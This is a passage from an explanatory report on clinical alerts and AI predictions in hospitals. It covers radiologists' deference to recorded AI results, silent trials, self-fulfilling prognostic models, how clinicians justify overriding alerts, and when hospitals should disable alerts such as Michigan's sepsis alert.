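A record could also make clinicians afraid to reject a bad prediction. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. In three sessions they also saw results that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had made 12 of these results wrong: eight false alarms and four missed cancers. In some sessions they told the radiologists that the AI results would be kept on file, and in another that the results would not be kept.

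| Session | Unneeded scans after a false alarm | Missed cancers after a false all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI results deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI results kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI results kept, suspicious area outlined | 80.5% | 20.7% |

When the results stayed on file, the radiologists accepted more false alarms (*p* = 0.03). They also seemed to miss more cancers, but that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI feels legally safer when there is a record of what it found.

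The results look more like deference to the software than defensive medicine in the usual sense of ordering extra tests to be safe. Radiologists who were only being cautious would have ordered more scans even when the AI found nothing, and so missed fewer cancers. On a ward, deference could lead to unnecessary antibiotics after a false sepsis alert and less attention to a sick patient with a low score.

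The record had a small effect compared with the AI itself, which accounts for about 29 of the 35 percentage points by which unneeded scans rose. The analysis also covered only five radiologists with eight false alarms each, so the difference between keeping and deleting the results comes to about two readings out of 40. The effect could be larger in practice, though, because these radiologists knew that nobody could sue them over an X-ray in an experiment.

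The experiment is also the closest thing to a direct test of the argument for transparency. The record made it harder to go against the AI, as the argument predicts, but it did so in cases where the AI was wrong. A hospital can reduce this problem by reviewing both the false alerts that staff accepted and the true ones they overrode, so that agreeing is not automatically the safe choice. It can also show staff what the prediction refers to. The radiologists missed fewer cancers when the software outlined the suspicious area than when it kept the results without an outline (*p* = 0.04), but the outlined session always came last, so practice may have helped.

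Sepsis alerts may put less pressure on staff to agree, since most are false and staff already dismiss most of them. But a court looks at one patient at a time, so a hospital that wants staff to override alerts honestly should be ready to show that eight of every nine patients with the alert did not have sepsis.

### Silent trials

A silent trial deliberately hides predictions from staff but can still meet all four conditions of the argument. The software stores every score, the researchers can't change the scores afterwards, someone has approved the trial and given a reason, and the researchers have a strong reason to read the results.

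Silent trials reveal faults that tests on old data miss. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes a system for running models inside hospital records, gives two examples. Live data may not reach the model properly, or the developers may have selected their test patients using information available only after the moment of prediction. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) call the shortage of local evidence on performance, equity and safety a major gap, which silent trials could help fill.

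*STEP* (2026), a paper on testing AI for pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations in 16 countries. Researchers who reviewed such trials told mivision that some measured things of no clinical use and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. There are no formal guidelines yet, though Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* says the international CANAIRI project is developing some.

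It is ethically hard to say what researchers owe a patient whose hidden score is very high. The usual answer is the same care the patient would get if the model did not exist. That is reasonable at the start of a study, when nobody knows whether an alert would help. It could even do harm, as the kidney alerts at two Connecticut hospitals may have done. The answer becomes harder to defend as results accumulate. If the scores prove accurate halfway through the study and an effective treatment exists, researchers who can see current scores know something that could help a patient now.

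Researchers can deal with this before the trial begins by arranging to see the scores only after the outcomes are known, or by agreeing on a score above which they would call the ward. They should also set an end date, because hospitals can easily leave a model running unseen for years. Nobody acts on the alerts in a silent trial, so it can't settle whether they help patients. A promising model should therefore move on to a trial in which staff see its predictions.

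Patients may also have a claim to know that AI is involved. Harvard AIM's *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* argues that disclosure is a minimum when a trial uses patients' data and may affect clinical decisions, because they often can't tell that AI is being used. A truly silent trial affects no decisions, so a general notice seems enough until staff see the scores.

### Predictions that bring about what they predict

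Hiding a prediction may also be justified if showing it would make it come true. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will die soon, doctors withhold treatment because it seems futile, and the patient dies. The prediction looks correct, although treatment might have saved the patient.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, analyze this mathematically. A model *f* estimates a patient's chance of survival from some feature *x*, and doctors treat only if *f*(*x*) is above a threshold λ. They call the model harmful if some group does worse than under the old policy, and self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors use it.

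Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital decides to spare the patients with the shortest expected survival, who have fast-growing tumours, from a treatment with unpleasant side effects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. With invented numbers, the result could look like this:

| Tumour | Survivors of 100 when everyone gets treatment | Survivors of 100 when doctors follow the model |
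|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60 | 60 (treated) |
| Fast-growing | 40 | 20 (untreated) |

Doctors stop treating the patients the model predicted would die, and twenty more patients die as a result. The model's AUROC, which measures how well it separates survivors from non-survivors, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. A reviewer who checked only accuracy would conclude that the model was working well.

A useful alert can instead lower a model's AUROC, because fewer high-risk patients die when staff give them an effective treatment they would otherwise have gone without. van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model whose predicted risks match outcomes both before and after doctors start using it has not changed those outcomes. The proofs assume a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, but the warning seems sound.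 An audit log needs to record which treatments patients received after a prediction, or its reader could keep a harmful model and retire a useful one.

This is a reason to hide a prediction of death from people deciding whether to withhold treatment, at least until a trial has shown that withholding it does no harm. Other staff may still need to see such predictions. In the electrocardiogram trial, warnings that patients were likely to die were followed by fewer deaths, presumably because doctors gave those patients more attention. A hospital could show the score to a team that offers extra care and keep it out of decisions about who gets an intensive care bed.

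It should also watch for alerts that affect one another. RWJBarnabas sends no deterioration messages about patients in comfort care. If a death prediction led staff to move a patient to comfort care too early, that rule would block any later deterioration messages about that patient.

### Patients who do not want to know

Some patients would rather not learn what a model predicts about them. *Ethical Implications of Alzheimer's Disease Prediction in Asymptomatic Individuals through Artificial Intelligence* argues that people without symptoms should get an AI prediction of Alzheimer's only if they ask for one, and only in research. The paper's reasons are that their wishes should be respected and that, when it was published, no treatment could change the course of the disease. A frightening prediction may do a patient more harm than good if nobody can act on it.

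The argument is much weaker for sepsis or sudden decline, where treatment can help within hours and a patient may be too ill to be asked. Even when it holds, it is a reason to keep the prediction from the patient, not from the staff. The hospital can record that the patient chose not to know, so that nobody later thinks the staff concealed the result. It should also ask again if a treatment becomes available, because the patient may have declined only because nothing could be done.

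## When may a clinician override a single alert, and what should be written down?

An audit log can record who dismissed an alert and the reason they gave, but someone still has to judge whether that reason was good enough. An override is justified if the clinician has read the alert and has a specific reason to think that following it would not help this patient or would do more harm than good. It can be justified even if the patient later comes to harm, because the clinician can use only what is known at the time.

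### Good grounds and poor ones

The comments doctors typed when overriding one alert cover most of the good grounds for an override. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied a pop-up at 15 US primary care clinics. It advised doctors to start or increase a blood pressure drug for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. Four of the examples below are comments from that study, and the example in the second row comes from a drug interaction alert in Philadelphia.

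| Ground | Example | Why it can justify an override |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician knows a fact that the software lacks | "home BP excellent" | The patient's blood pressure may be high only at the clinic |
| The patient is a known exception | The patient needs an otherwise forbidden antibiotic to prevent a type of pneumonia | The people who wrote the rule allowed for this case |
| Someone is already treating the danger | "already seen by Renal" | A kidney specialist may have the problem in hand |
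| Following the alert would be more dangerous | "angioedema to ACE!" | A drug of the recommended type once caused a dangerous swelling |
| The patient refuses after hearing the risks | "Pt refuses" | Patients may decline treatment |

These comments are too short to show that each override was right. We can't tell from "Pt refuses" whether the patient knew that untreated high blood pressure can damage the kidneys, and a refusal is a good reason to override only if they did. "Already seen by Renal" shows that a specialist saw the patient, but not that the specialist is managing the blood pressure.

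Lack of time is a good reason to override an alert when the patient can't wait, but a poor one when the clinician is merely busy. A doctor treating a cardiac arrest should not stop to read about a mild drug interaction. Habit is also a poor reason. A doctor who dismisses every allergy alert unread will be right about most of them, but will also dismiss the one about a patient who nearly died from the drug.

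Another health professional's approval is also a weak reason by itself to override an alert. Six of the 18 typed explanations in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* were that another health professional had recommended the drug. That person may have considered the interaction, or may never have seen the alert. Some doctors who got the kidney alert replied that they were not the patient's primary care doctor. They were probably right not to act, but the patient remains at risk until the alert reaches someone who will act on it.

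One of these grounds is harder to use when the alert comes from an AI prediction. A drug alert follows a stated rule, so a doctor can say which exception applies, but a sepsis score has no such rule. The clinician instead has to explain the readings behind the score and then check that explanation, as Nurse A did with the fast pulse.

### One drug alert, two overrides

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe an alert at the University of Pennsylvania against prescribing the two together. The hospital allowed the combination when the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, an infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems.

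In the two invented cases below, the doctor gets a softer version of this alert, which accepts any reason.

| | Dr E | Dr F |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Takes warfarin for an artificial heart valve and has a weak immune system after a transplant | Takes warfarin for an irregular heartbeat and has a bladder infection |
| Why this antibiotic? | To prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia | Dr F usually prescribes it, though another would work |
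| Reason entered | "Pneumocystis prevention. Warfarin dose lowered. Clotting tests Monday and Thursday; I will check them" | "Will monitor" |
| Next step | Orders both tests | Orders no tests |

Dr E's override is good and Dr F's is bad, even if only Dr E's patient bleeds. But Dr F's entry would look normal in a log. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, clinicians chose "will monitor as recommended" for 218 of 496 overrides, more than any other coded reason. To tell whether a clinician meant it, a reviewer has to look for the test.

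### Does asking for a reason change what clinicians do?

The best evidence comes from antibiotic prescribing. Viruses cause most acute respiratory infections in adults, so antibiotics usually don't help, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomized trial of ways to discourage these prescriptions, including requiring clinicians to explain them.

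*Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013), the trial's protocol, describes the method, which the researchers call accountable justification. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a diagnosis such as a cold or influenza, a pop-up showed a summary of the guideline and a box for the clinician's reason. Clinicians had to use their own words, as there was no list of reasons to choose from. The software copied the reason into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If the clinician left the box empty, the software recorded "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Clinicians who cancelled the order did not have to give a reason.

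Persell and colleagues expected this to work partly because it reminded clinicians of a professional standard and exposed their decisions to colleagues' judgment. It also made not prescribing the easier choice. The software didn't show the prompt for patients with certain other illnesses, to whom the guideline might not apply, which spared clinicians from explaining some obvious exceptions.

The researchers assigned whole practices at random to different combinations of the prompt, a list of alternative treatments, and emails that compared each clinician with the best performers. The interventions lasted 18 months. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, then checked what happened in the year after they ended. Healio's *Long-term interventions needed to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*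 (2017) gives these rates of inappropriate prescribing:

| Group | When the interventions ended | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Education about guidelines only | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Emails comparing clinicians | 4.8% | 6.3% |

When the trial ended, clinicians who had to give reasons were prescribing far fewer unnecessary antibiotics than the control group. Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) reports that the prompt and the emails prevented one unnecessary prescription for every eight patients. The rates in the table suggest a somewhat smaller benefit, about one for every 11 or 12 patients.

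Most of the prompt's benefit disappeared within a year of its removal. The gap between the justification group and the control group shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6, while the gap for the email group shrank from 9.4 points to 5.5. The researchers suggest that clinicians who got the emails came to see careful prescribing as part of their identity, whereas the others had relied on the prompt. A hospital that wants clinicians to keep justifying their overrides should therefore expect to keep asking. Telling them how their decisions compare with their colleagues' may also help. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of randomized trials in children, found that accountability and feedback reduced unnecessary antibiotics more consistently than digital tools used alone.

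Clinicians mostly accepted the guideline behind the antibiotic prompt, but disagreement with a guideline may limit an alert's effect. In *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues (2026) examined alerts from a trial at NYU Langone Health in New York. The alerts urged doctors to reduce diabetes drugs for patients aged 75 and over, because intensive treatment can cause low blood sugar and falls. Doctors could comment but did not have to, and they also got monthly emails comparing them with their peers. The trial found no significant effect on prescribing, and the most common complaint in the doctors' comments was that they disagreed with the guideline. Asking these doctors for a reason might have produced better explanations without changing many decisions.

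It is also unclear how well the antibiotic result applies to AI predictions. The prompt was usually right because it appeared only for diagnoses that rarely call for antibiotics, but most sepsis alerts are false. If dismissing an alert takes much more effort than accepting it, some clinicians may order unneeded tests or antibiotics to avoid the paperwork. Keeping a record had a similar effect on the radiologists in the X-ray experiment.

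*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, the protocol for a randomized trial, describes a model that predicts which patients are at elevated risk of an overdose. Clinicians have to justify a prescription only if the model flags the patient and the prescription itself is risky, such as one that starts an opioid, sets a high dose, or combines opioids with benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives. Requiring both conditions should reduce the number of explanations clinicians have to give, but the protocol has no results on whether this approach protects patients.

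### What doctors chose when they had to give a reason

Samal and colleagues also used accountable justification, but let doctors choose from a list and add a comment if they wished. The kidney alert appeared 1,243 times during the trial, and doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time.

| Response | Number of alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Override: will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 | 23% |
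| Override: will review chart | 188 | 15% |
| Override: will discuss with patient | 179 | 14% |
| Override: other | 81 | 7% |
| Override: will order different dose | 11 | 1% |
| Defer: remind me next visit | 182 | 15% |
| Neither override nor defer | 319 | 26% |

The three most common reasons account for 650 of the 742 overrides, or 88%, and all three are promises to do something later. Samal and colleagues think these reasons show that doctors understood the advice and had good clinical reasons to wait. That may be right, but the list gave doctors few other choices, and none for a patient who couldn't tolerate the drug or an alert that was wrong. The alert also appeared when the doctor opened the chart, often before they had spoken to the patient, so "will review chart" may have been the only honest answer.

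Doctors could avoid giving a reason by asking for a reminder at the next visit. They did this 182 times, and in 18 of those cases they deferred the alert again at a later visit. Some were probably short of time, but Samal and colleagues accept that deferral may have been a way to avoid giving a reason. If a hospital asks doctors for a reason when they override an alert but not when they defer it, it will get fewer reasons than it expects.

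Despite all these overrides, the alert seems to have helped. Doctors who received it ordered care in line with its advice more often than doctors who did not (49.9% against 34.6%), and their patients' blood pressure improved significantly more. Many doctors dismissed the pop-up and then ordered the drug themselves in the usual way, so counting these overrides as rejections would have underestimated the alert's effect.

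### Are the chosen reasons true?

A reason chosen from a list is easy to count, but it often gives little information about why the clinician dismissed the alert. At the two Saudi hospitals in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, clinicians gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override", which identifies who made the decision but not why. A reviewer would therefore not learn why clinicians overrode the alert in about four in five cases.

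The list of override reasons can be at fault. At the University of Alabama at Birmingham, Masud and colleagues found that the most common reason for overriding an allergy alert was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 42.8%. An allergy is not a drug interaction, so this answer describes a different problem. In most cases the patient had already received the drug, but none of the nine reasons in the study's table was that the patient had tolerated it. The closest was "Allergy information not correct", which clinicians chose for fewer than one override in 200. Physicians there admitted to picking meaningless reasons, some of which were the default answer.

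Hospitals can improve the list of override reasons by matching it to clinicians' actual reasons and leaving the default answer blank. They can also check some answers automatically. If a doctor chooses "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", the software can look for a second reading later that day. If it finds one after most of these overrides, doctors are probably giving the reason truthfully. If it doesn't, they are using the reason to get past the alert.

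Typing their own reasons gives clinicians more freedom, but many will enter anything that closes the window. In the Saudi study, clinicians typed reasons for 13,461 overrides, fewer than 0.5% of the total, and 68% of these reasons were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". About one override in 1,000 had an understandable typed reason. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, doctors chose "other" for 98 overrides but explained only 18 of them.

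### Comments that expose faulty alerts

A few good comments can still be useful, because clinicians notice faults that the alert's designers missed. Doctors entered 98 comments on the kidney alert. One wrote "Does not have CKD" (chronic kidney disease), which suggests that either the software had picked the wrong patient or the doctor had missed the diagnosis, and the hospital would want to know in either case. Another wrote "Never met him yet. This field is too early", which identifies the problem with showing the alert as soon as the chart opens.

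Faults of this kind are common enough to be worth looking for. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that asked doctors to verify the drugs a newly admitted patient takes at home. It fired by mistake if the doctor started before the pharmacist had finished. A comment as short as "pharmacy not done" would have pointed to the cause, which the override rate alone could not show.

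Comments are more useful for finding out what is wrong with an alert than for estimating how often it fails. At NYU Langone, clinicians commented on only 764 of 66,634 diabetes alerts. They disagreed with the guideline in 308 comments, complained in 203 that the alert didn't fit their work, for instance because it had reached the wrong person, and mentioned the patient's preferences in 69. The comments were mostly negative, and women were less likely to leave one. A hospital should not assume that the clinicians who didn't comment had the same complaints.

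A large hospital can collect more comments than its reviewers have time to read. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, tested whether a language model could summarize them. They took a year's comments on eight alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and had two physicians and GPT-4 each write a summary for every alert. Five experts rated the 24 summaries. GPT-4 wrote five of the eight highest-rated summaries, and the experts found its summaries significantly more complete and useful than the physicians'.

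This test was small and the scores were modest. In one comparison, GPT-4 scored 3.4 out of 5 and the physicians scored 2.7. Newer models may well do better. A summary is good at showing the most frequent complaint, but the most important comment may appear only once. If one doctor reports that an alert recommended a drug that had caused a patient's throat to swell, a reviewer needs to read that comment in full. A hospital could ask the model to list every comment that mentions harm and summarize the rest.

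### When a hard stop delays treatment

If clinicians give empty reasons, a hospital may be tempted to stop accepting reasons at all. The University of Pennsylvania nearly did this with its warfarin alert, which blocked the order unless the clinician telephoned the pharmacist or stated that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia.

Brian Strom and colleagues tested the alert in a randomized trial, published in 2010, with nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners. In the control group, a pharmacist telephoned clinicians about the danger, as was already the hospital's practice. The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the intervention group, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions when a control clinician would have triggered one. The effect was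 strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

The alert also delayed or prevented treatment that patients needed. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient who needed it to prevent infection never got it. Two others got warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. Alerts involved only 52 patients in the intervention group, so about one in 13 of them had a treatment problem of this kind.

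The university's research ethics board ended the trial early. It had at first been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether the control group should go without it. The researchers found no infections or clots caused by the delays, and they did not establish how many patients the alert saved from bleeding. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether the alert did more harm than good. Strom and Schinnar conclude that hospitals should test such alerts as carefully as they test drugs.

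The options for overriding the alert seem to have been too limited. Clinicians used the Pneumocystis exception only seven times, and for anything else they had to reach a pharmacist. A pharmacist's advice is valuable, but it could often come after the first dose. A better design would let the clinician give a reason, start treatment and immediately notify the pharmacist. A full block makes sense only when the order could be right for almost no patients.

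Even an alert that accepts any answer can cause mistakes if clinicians must respond before they can work. Samal and colleagues call their kidney alert a hard stop because doctors could not open the chart without responding, although they were free to override it. The recommended drug was already ticked, and in four cases doctors seem to have ordered it by accident, and the patients noticed. One patient found the blood pressure drug losartan on a list of their medicines and wrote to say they had never taken it.

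### How much time does a reason field take?

The time spent recording override reasons depends mainly on the number of alerts. Clinicians at the Birmingham hospital, which has 1,306 beds, overrode 100,418 allergy alerts in 2023. Choosing a reason from a list might take 5 seconds, typing one 20, and typing a reason with a follow-up plan 40. These times are guesses, and a hospital could replace them with its own measurements.

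| Rule for allergy overrides | Calculation | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Coded reason for all | 100,418 × 5 seconds | 139 |
| Typed reason for all | 100,418 × 20 seconds | 558 |
| Reason and plan for life-threatening reactions, code for half of the rest, nothing for the other half | 7,990 × 40 seconds + 46,214 × 5 seconds | 153 |

Typing a reason for every allergy alert override would take about a third of one full-time job, which a hospital of this size could manage. But there are many other types of alert. The two Saudi hospitals recorded about 4.2 million overrides of drug alerts in the period studied. At 20 seconds each, typing reasons for them would have taken about 23,000 hours, or around 13 years of full-time work.

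The graded rule in the last row takes only slightly more time than requiring a code for everything, and 58% of that time goes to the most dangerous reactions, where a written reason is most likely to be useful. The calculation leaves out the disruption from interrupting people, which could matter more than the time they spend typing. It also doesn't account for clinicians getting tired of explaining themselves and entering "x", as one doctor did with the kidney alert.

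### A graded minimum record

How much a clinician should have to write depends on the harm the writing might prevent. Suppose having to state a plan makes a clinician reconsider a harmful override once in every 1,000 times. If each plan takes 40 seconds to write, preventing one such mistake takes about 11 hours of staff time. That much time is easily justified to prevent a fatal allergic reaction, but not to prevent an itch. The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, but the conclusion holds over a wide range of rates because the harms differ so much.

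This suggests a minimum record with three levels. At every level, the audit log should capture everything else automatically.

| If the alert is right, ignoring it could cause | What the clinician enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor or brief discomfort | Nothing | Nausea from a drug |
| Serious harm that staff would probably have time to correct | One coded reason | High blood pressure in a patient with kidney disease |
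| Death or permanent injury | A reason in words, and a follow-up plan | A severe allergy, or warfarin with the antibiotic |

An alert too trivial to justify asking for an override reason is probably too trivial to interrupt anyone, so the hospital could show it passively instead. For serious alerts, the list of codes should match the good grounds for an override, with two more options for alerts that are wrong and alerts that should go to someone else. Choosing the last option should forward the alert, so that "Not PCP" doesn't just dismiss it. Clinicians who defer a serious alert should also have to give a code, at least the second time.

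For life-threatening alerts, the plan should say what someone will check, when, and who is responsible, so that it acts as a safeguard when the alert is overridden. Dr E's entry does this in three short sentences. The safeguard would be stronger if the software turned the plan into an order for the blood test and reminded Dr E if no result arrived. This would also make a false promise to monitor much easier to find. When the patient refuses treatment, the entry should say which risks the clinician explained.

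The form must never hold up urgent treatment. In an emergency, the clinician should be able to override with one click and complete the record later in the shift.

The highest level works poorly for alerts that are nearly always wrong. Birmingham's clinicians overrode almost 8,000 alerts about life-threatening reactions in a year, and asking for a written plan each time would soon produce thousands of copied sentences. Masud and colleagues found that in 52% of all the hospital's allergy alerts, the patient had received the drug after staff recorded the allergy. Clinicians should not have to keep explaining an exception that the software could find in the patient's record.

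Sepsis alerts are also mostly false, but there are fewer of them, so a hospital can often ask for a fuller record. If nurses had spent 40 seconds on each of COMPOSER's 235 alerts a month, the total would still have been under three hours. The record could be as short as the finding that explains the score and the time of the next check. To keep clinicians from accepting false alerts just to avoid writing, the hospital could also ask for a brief reason when they accept an alert, such as the sign of infection they found.

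## When may a hospital disable an alert for everyone?

In April 2020, the University of Michigan stopped sending sepsis alerts to its hospital staff. Its first COVID-19 patient had arrived three to four weeks earlier, and nurses were reporting more alerts than they could handle. The decision removed the warning for every patient in the hospital, including those nobody was worried about yet, so it needed stronger reasons than overriding an alert for one patient does.

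### What Michigan knew and did not know

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first Epic model at Michigan and three other health systems, using a threshold of 6 and allowing at most one alert per patient per day. The table compares the week beginning three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the week beginning three weeks after it.

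| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | 35% fewer |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | 43% more |
| Share of patients with an alert that day | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That helps explain why a larger share of them set off alerts, but not why the total rose from the usual 953 a day to 1,363, since removing patients doesn't add alerts. The extra 410 must have come from new patients who were sicker than usual, or from a model that had begun to give similar patients higher scores.

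The increase of 410 alerts a day averages about 17 per hospital, but it was generally larger at big hospitals, and two weeks later the daily total had reached 1,504. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who headed Michigan's Clinical Intelligence Committee, said nurses had reported alerts at levels that "felt untenable".

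The hospital's committee on clinical AI made the decision. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), who include Singh, write in their letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that spurious alerts led to it. They call the problem dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it is later used on. Fever had been a better sign of bacterial sepsis before the pandemic than it was in April 2020, when many patients had a fever from the virus.

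This explanation is plausible, but the alert counts don't confirm it. Wong, Cao, Singh and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and they note that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short of time. If sepsis had become more common among the remaining patients, a larger share of the alerts could even have been true. The evidence shows that nurses were getting more alerts than they could cope with, but not that more of the alerts were false.

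A true alert could also have been less useful than before, because hospitals had mostly designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, and antibiotics don't treat viral infections.

Neither group of researchers mentions any check that replaced the alerts, or what happened to patients while the alerts were off. Wong, Cao and colleagues write that the hospital "paused" the alerts, while Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues write that the committee decided to "decommission" the model. The difference matters because a hospital that pauses only the messages can keep storing the scores and use them to decide when to resume. The alerts had apparently returned by the time the count was published in November 2021, since Singh described Michigan's threshold in the present tense.

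The pause seems reasonable as an emergency measure. The nurses' reports were probably the best evidence available that month, and the model missed most sepsis cases even in normal times. But we can't tell whether the pause helped or harmed patients.

### A rule for keeping or disabling an alert

Michigan's case involved several separate questions: whether staff could respond, whether the alerts were true, whether a response would help, and what the alerts cost. A hospital can combine them in one rule. It should keep an alert if:

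*r* × PPV × *B* > *C* + *A*

The new terms are *r*, the share of true alerts that staff act on (the response rate), and *A*, the harm from drawing attention away from other alerts. *B* is still the benefit of acting on a true alert, which is zero for a patient whose doctor had already ordered antibiotics. *C* now includes any unnecessary tests or treatment.

All of these have to be in the same unit. Staff time is a convenient one, and *B* is then the time the hospital would be willing to spend to get the benefit once. The numbers below are invented, and both alerts go to the same staff.

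| | Sepsis alert | Drug interaction alert |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 60% | 2% |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 5% |
| Benefit per true alert acted on | 600 minutes | 200 minutes |
| **Expected benefit per alert** | **43 minutes** | **12 seconds** |
| Cost of handling | 10 minutes | 8 seconds |
| Attention taken from other alerts | 5 minutes | 11 seconds |
| **Total cost per alert** | **15 minutes** | **19 seconds** |
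| Decision | Keep | Disable |

The drug alert fails because it makes staff less likely to respond to other alerts. It would pass if the hospital counted only the eight seconds it takes to dismiss. Suppose staff get 1,000 of these drug alerts and 50 sepsis alerts a month, and disabling the drug alerts would raise the response rate to sepsis alerts from 60% to 65%. The gain would be 50 × 0.05 × 0.12 × 600 minutes, or 180 minutes a month, which is about 11 seconds per drug alert.

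Few hospitals have measured this effect, but some evidence supports it. AHRQ (2024), a project report on the website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes changes to patient monitoring at a children's hospital. The number of alarm notifications fell, nurses less often reported having to delay their responses, and staff responded faster to simulated critical alarms. The project made several changes, so the drop in notifications may not explain all of the improvement.

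The benefit is the hardest term to estimate, and the hospital can avoid putting an exact figure on it by rearranging the rule:

*B* > (*C* + *A*) / (*r* × PPV)

For the sepsis alert, the right-hand side is 15 / 0.072, or about 208 minutes. The committee then only has to decide whether catching one case of sepsis early is worth three and a half hours of staff time, and most people would find that easy to answer. For the drug alert, it has to decide whether preventing one such interaction is worth more than five hours. It might be if the interaction is fatal, but not if it causes mild nausea.

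### When the rule gives the wrong answer

A low response rate makes any alert look worthless, even one that staff are wrong to ignore. For example, a drug-dose warning for patients with weak kidneys might be right half the time, with each true alert that staff act on worth an hour and each alert imposing the same 19-second burden. If staff act on 1% of the true alerts, the expected benefit is 18 seconds per alert, and the alert narrowly fails. If they acted on 20%, the expected benefit would be six minutes. The kidney alerts in Nanji's outpatient study may have been like this.

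The hospital should therefore apply the rule twice, once with the current response rate and once with a rate it could realistically achieve. If the alert is worth keeping only at the achievable rate, the hospital should try to fix the alert before disabling it.

Sending the alert to different people might be enough. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, cites a study in which 180 nurses and 107 doctors or other prescribers evaluated 362 sepsis alerts. Nurses reported that 30% of alerts led to a change in the patient's care, while prescribers reported 9%. If we use these figures as response rates in the invented example, the sepsis alert is worth 22 minutes when it goes to nurses and 6 when it goes to prescribers, so it passes only if it goes to nurses. This comparison is rough because the figures are self-reported and include false alerts, and because a change a doctor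 makes may matter more to the patient than one a nurse makes.

An alert can also pass one month and fail the next without becoming less accurate. Suppose a pandemic makes staff so busy that they act on only 40% of true sepsis alerts, the benefit falls to 400 minutes because many infections are viral, and the total burden rises to 22 minutes. The alert is now worth 19 minutes, less than its burden, so a pause is justified until conditions improve. Something like this may have happened at Michigan.

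The Epic model's accuracy varies between hospitals, as Michigan Medicine reported, so one hospital's decision to disable an alert is weak evidence that another should. Within a hospital, an alert that fails on the general wards may still be worth keeping in the emergency department.

### Cutting alerts without disabling them

Many bad alerts have a fault that can be fixed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports on Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group that had 1,500 interruptive alerts. Its software recorded 51 million alert events in six months. About 93% were passive or never appeared on a screen, but the other 3.7 million interrupted someone.

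The Mayo team sorted the alerts by how often they fired and plotted the trends. The team then showed the worst ones to a panel of more than 30 doctors, nurses, pharmacists, managers and technical staff. The panel discussed why the hospital needed each alert, why staff overrode it, and whether it was worth more work. Because the panel already met regularly, the team could review these alerts in one session.

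Nurses overrode one of these alerts, for suicide risk, 98% of the time. A diagnosis such as depression on the long-term problem list could trigger it even if the patient was in hospital for something else, and nurses could not act on the alert from within the message. A committee that looked only at the override rate might have disabled it. Basing the alert on the reason for admission instead would remove many false alerts and still warn staff about patients admitted for mental illness.

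An alert can start to malfunction even if nobody has changed the software. Mayo had an alert for patients whose isolation precautions did not match their infection. In April 2023 it began firing much more often and came to account for almost 10% of all overrides. Technical staff found no error in its logic. The increase began around the time Mayo stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19. Bedside nurses, many of them new, also thought checking isolation rules was not their job. The team recommended sending the alert silently to infection control staff, which would spare the nurses the interruptions and keep the information.

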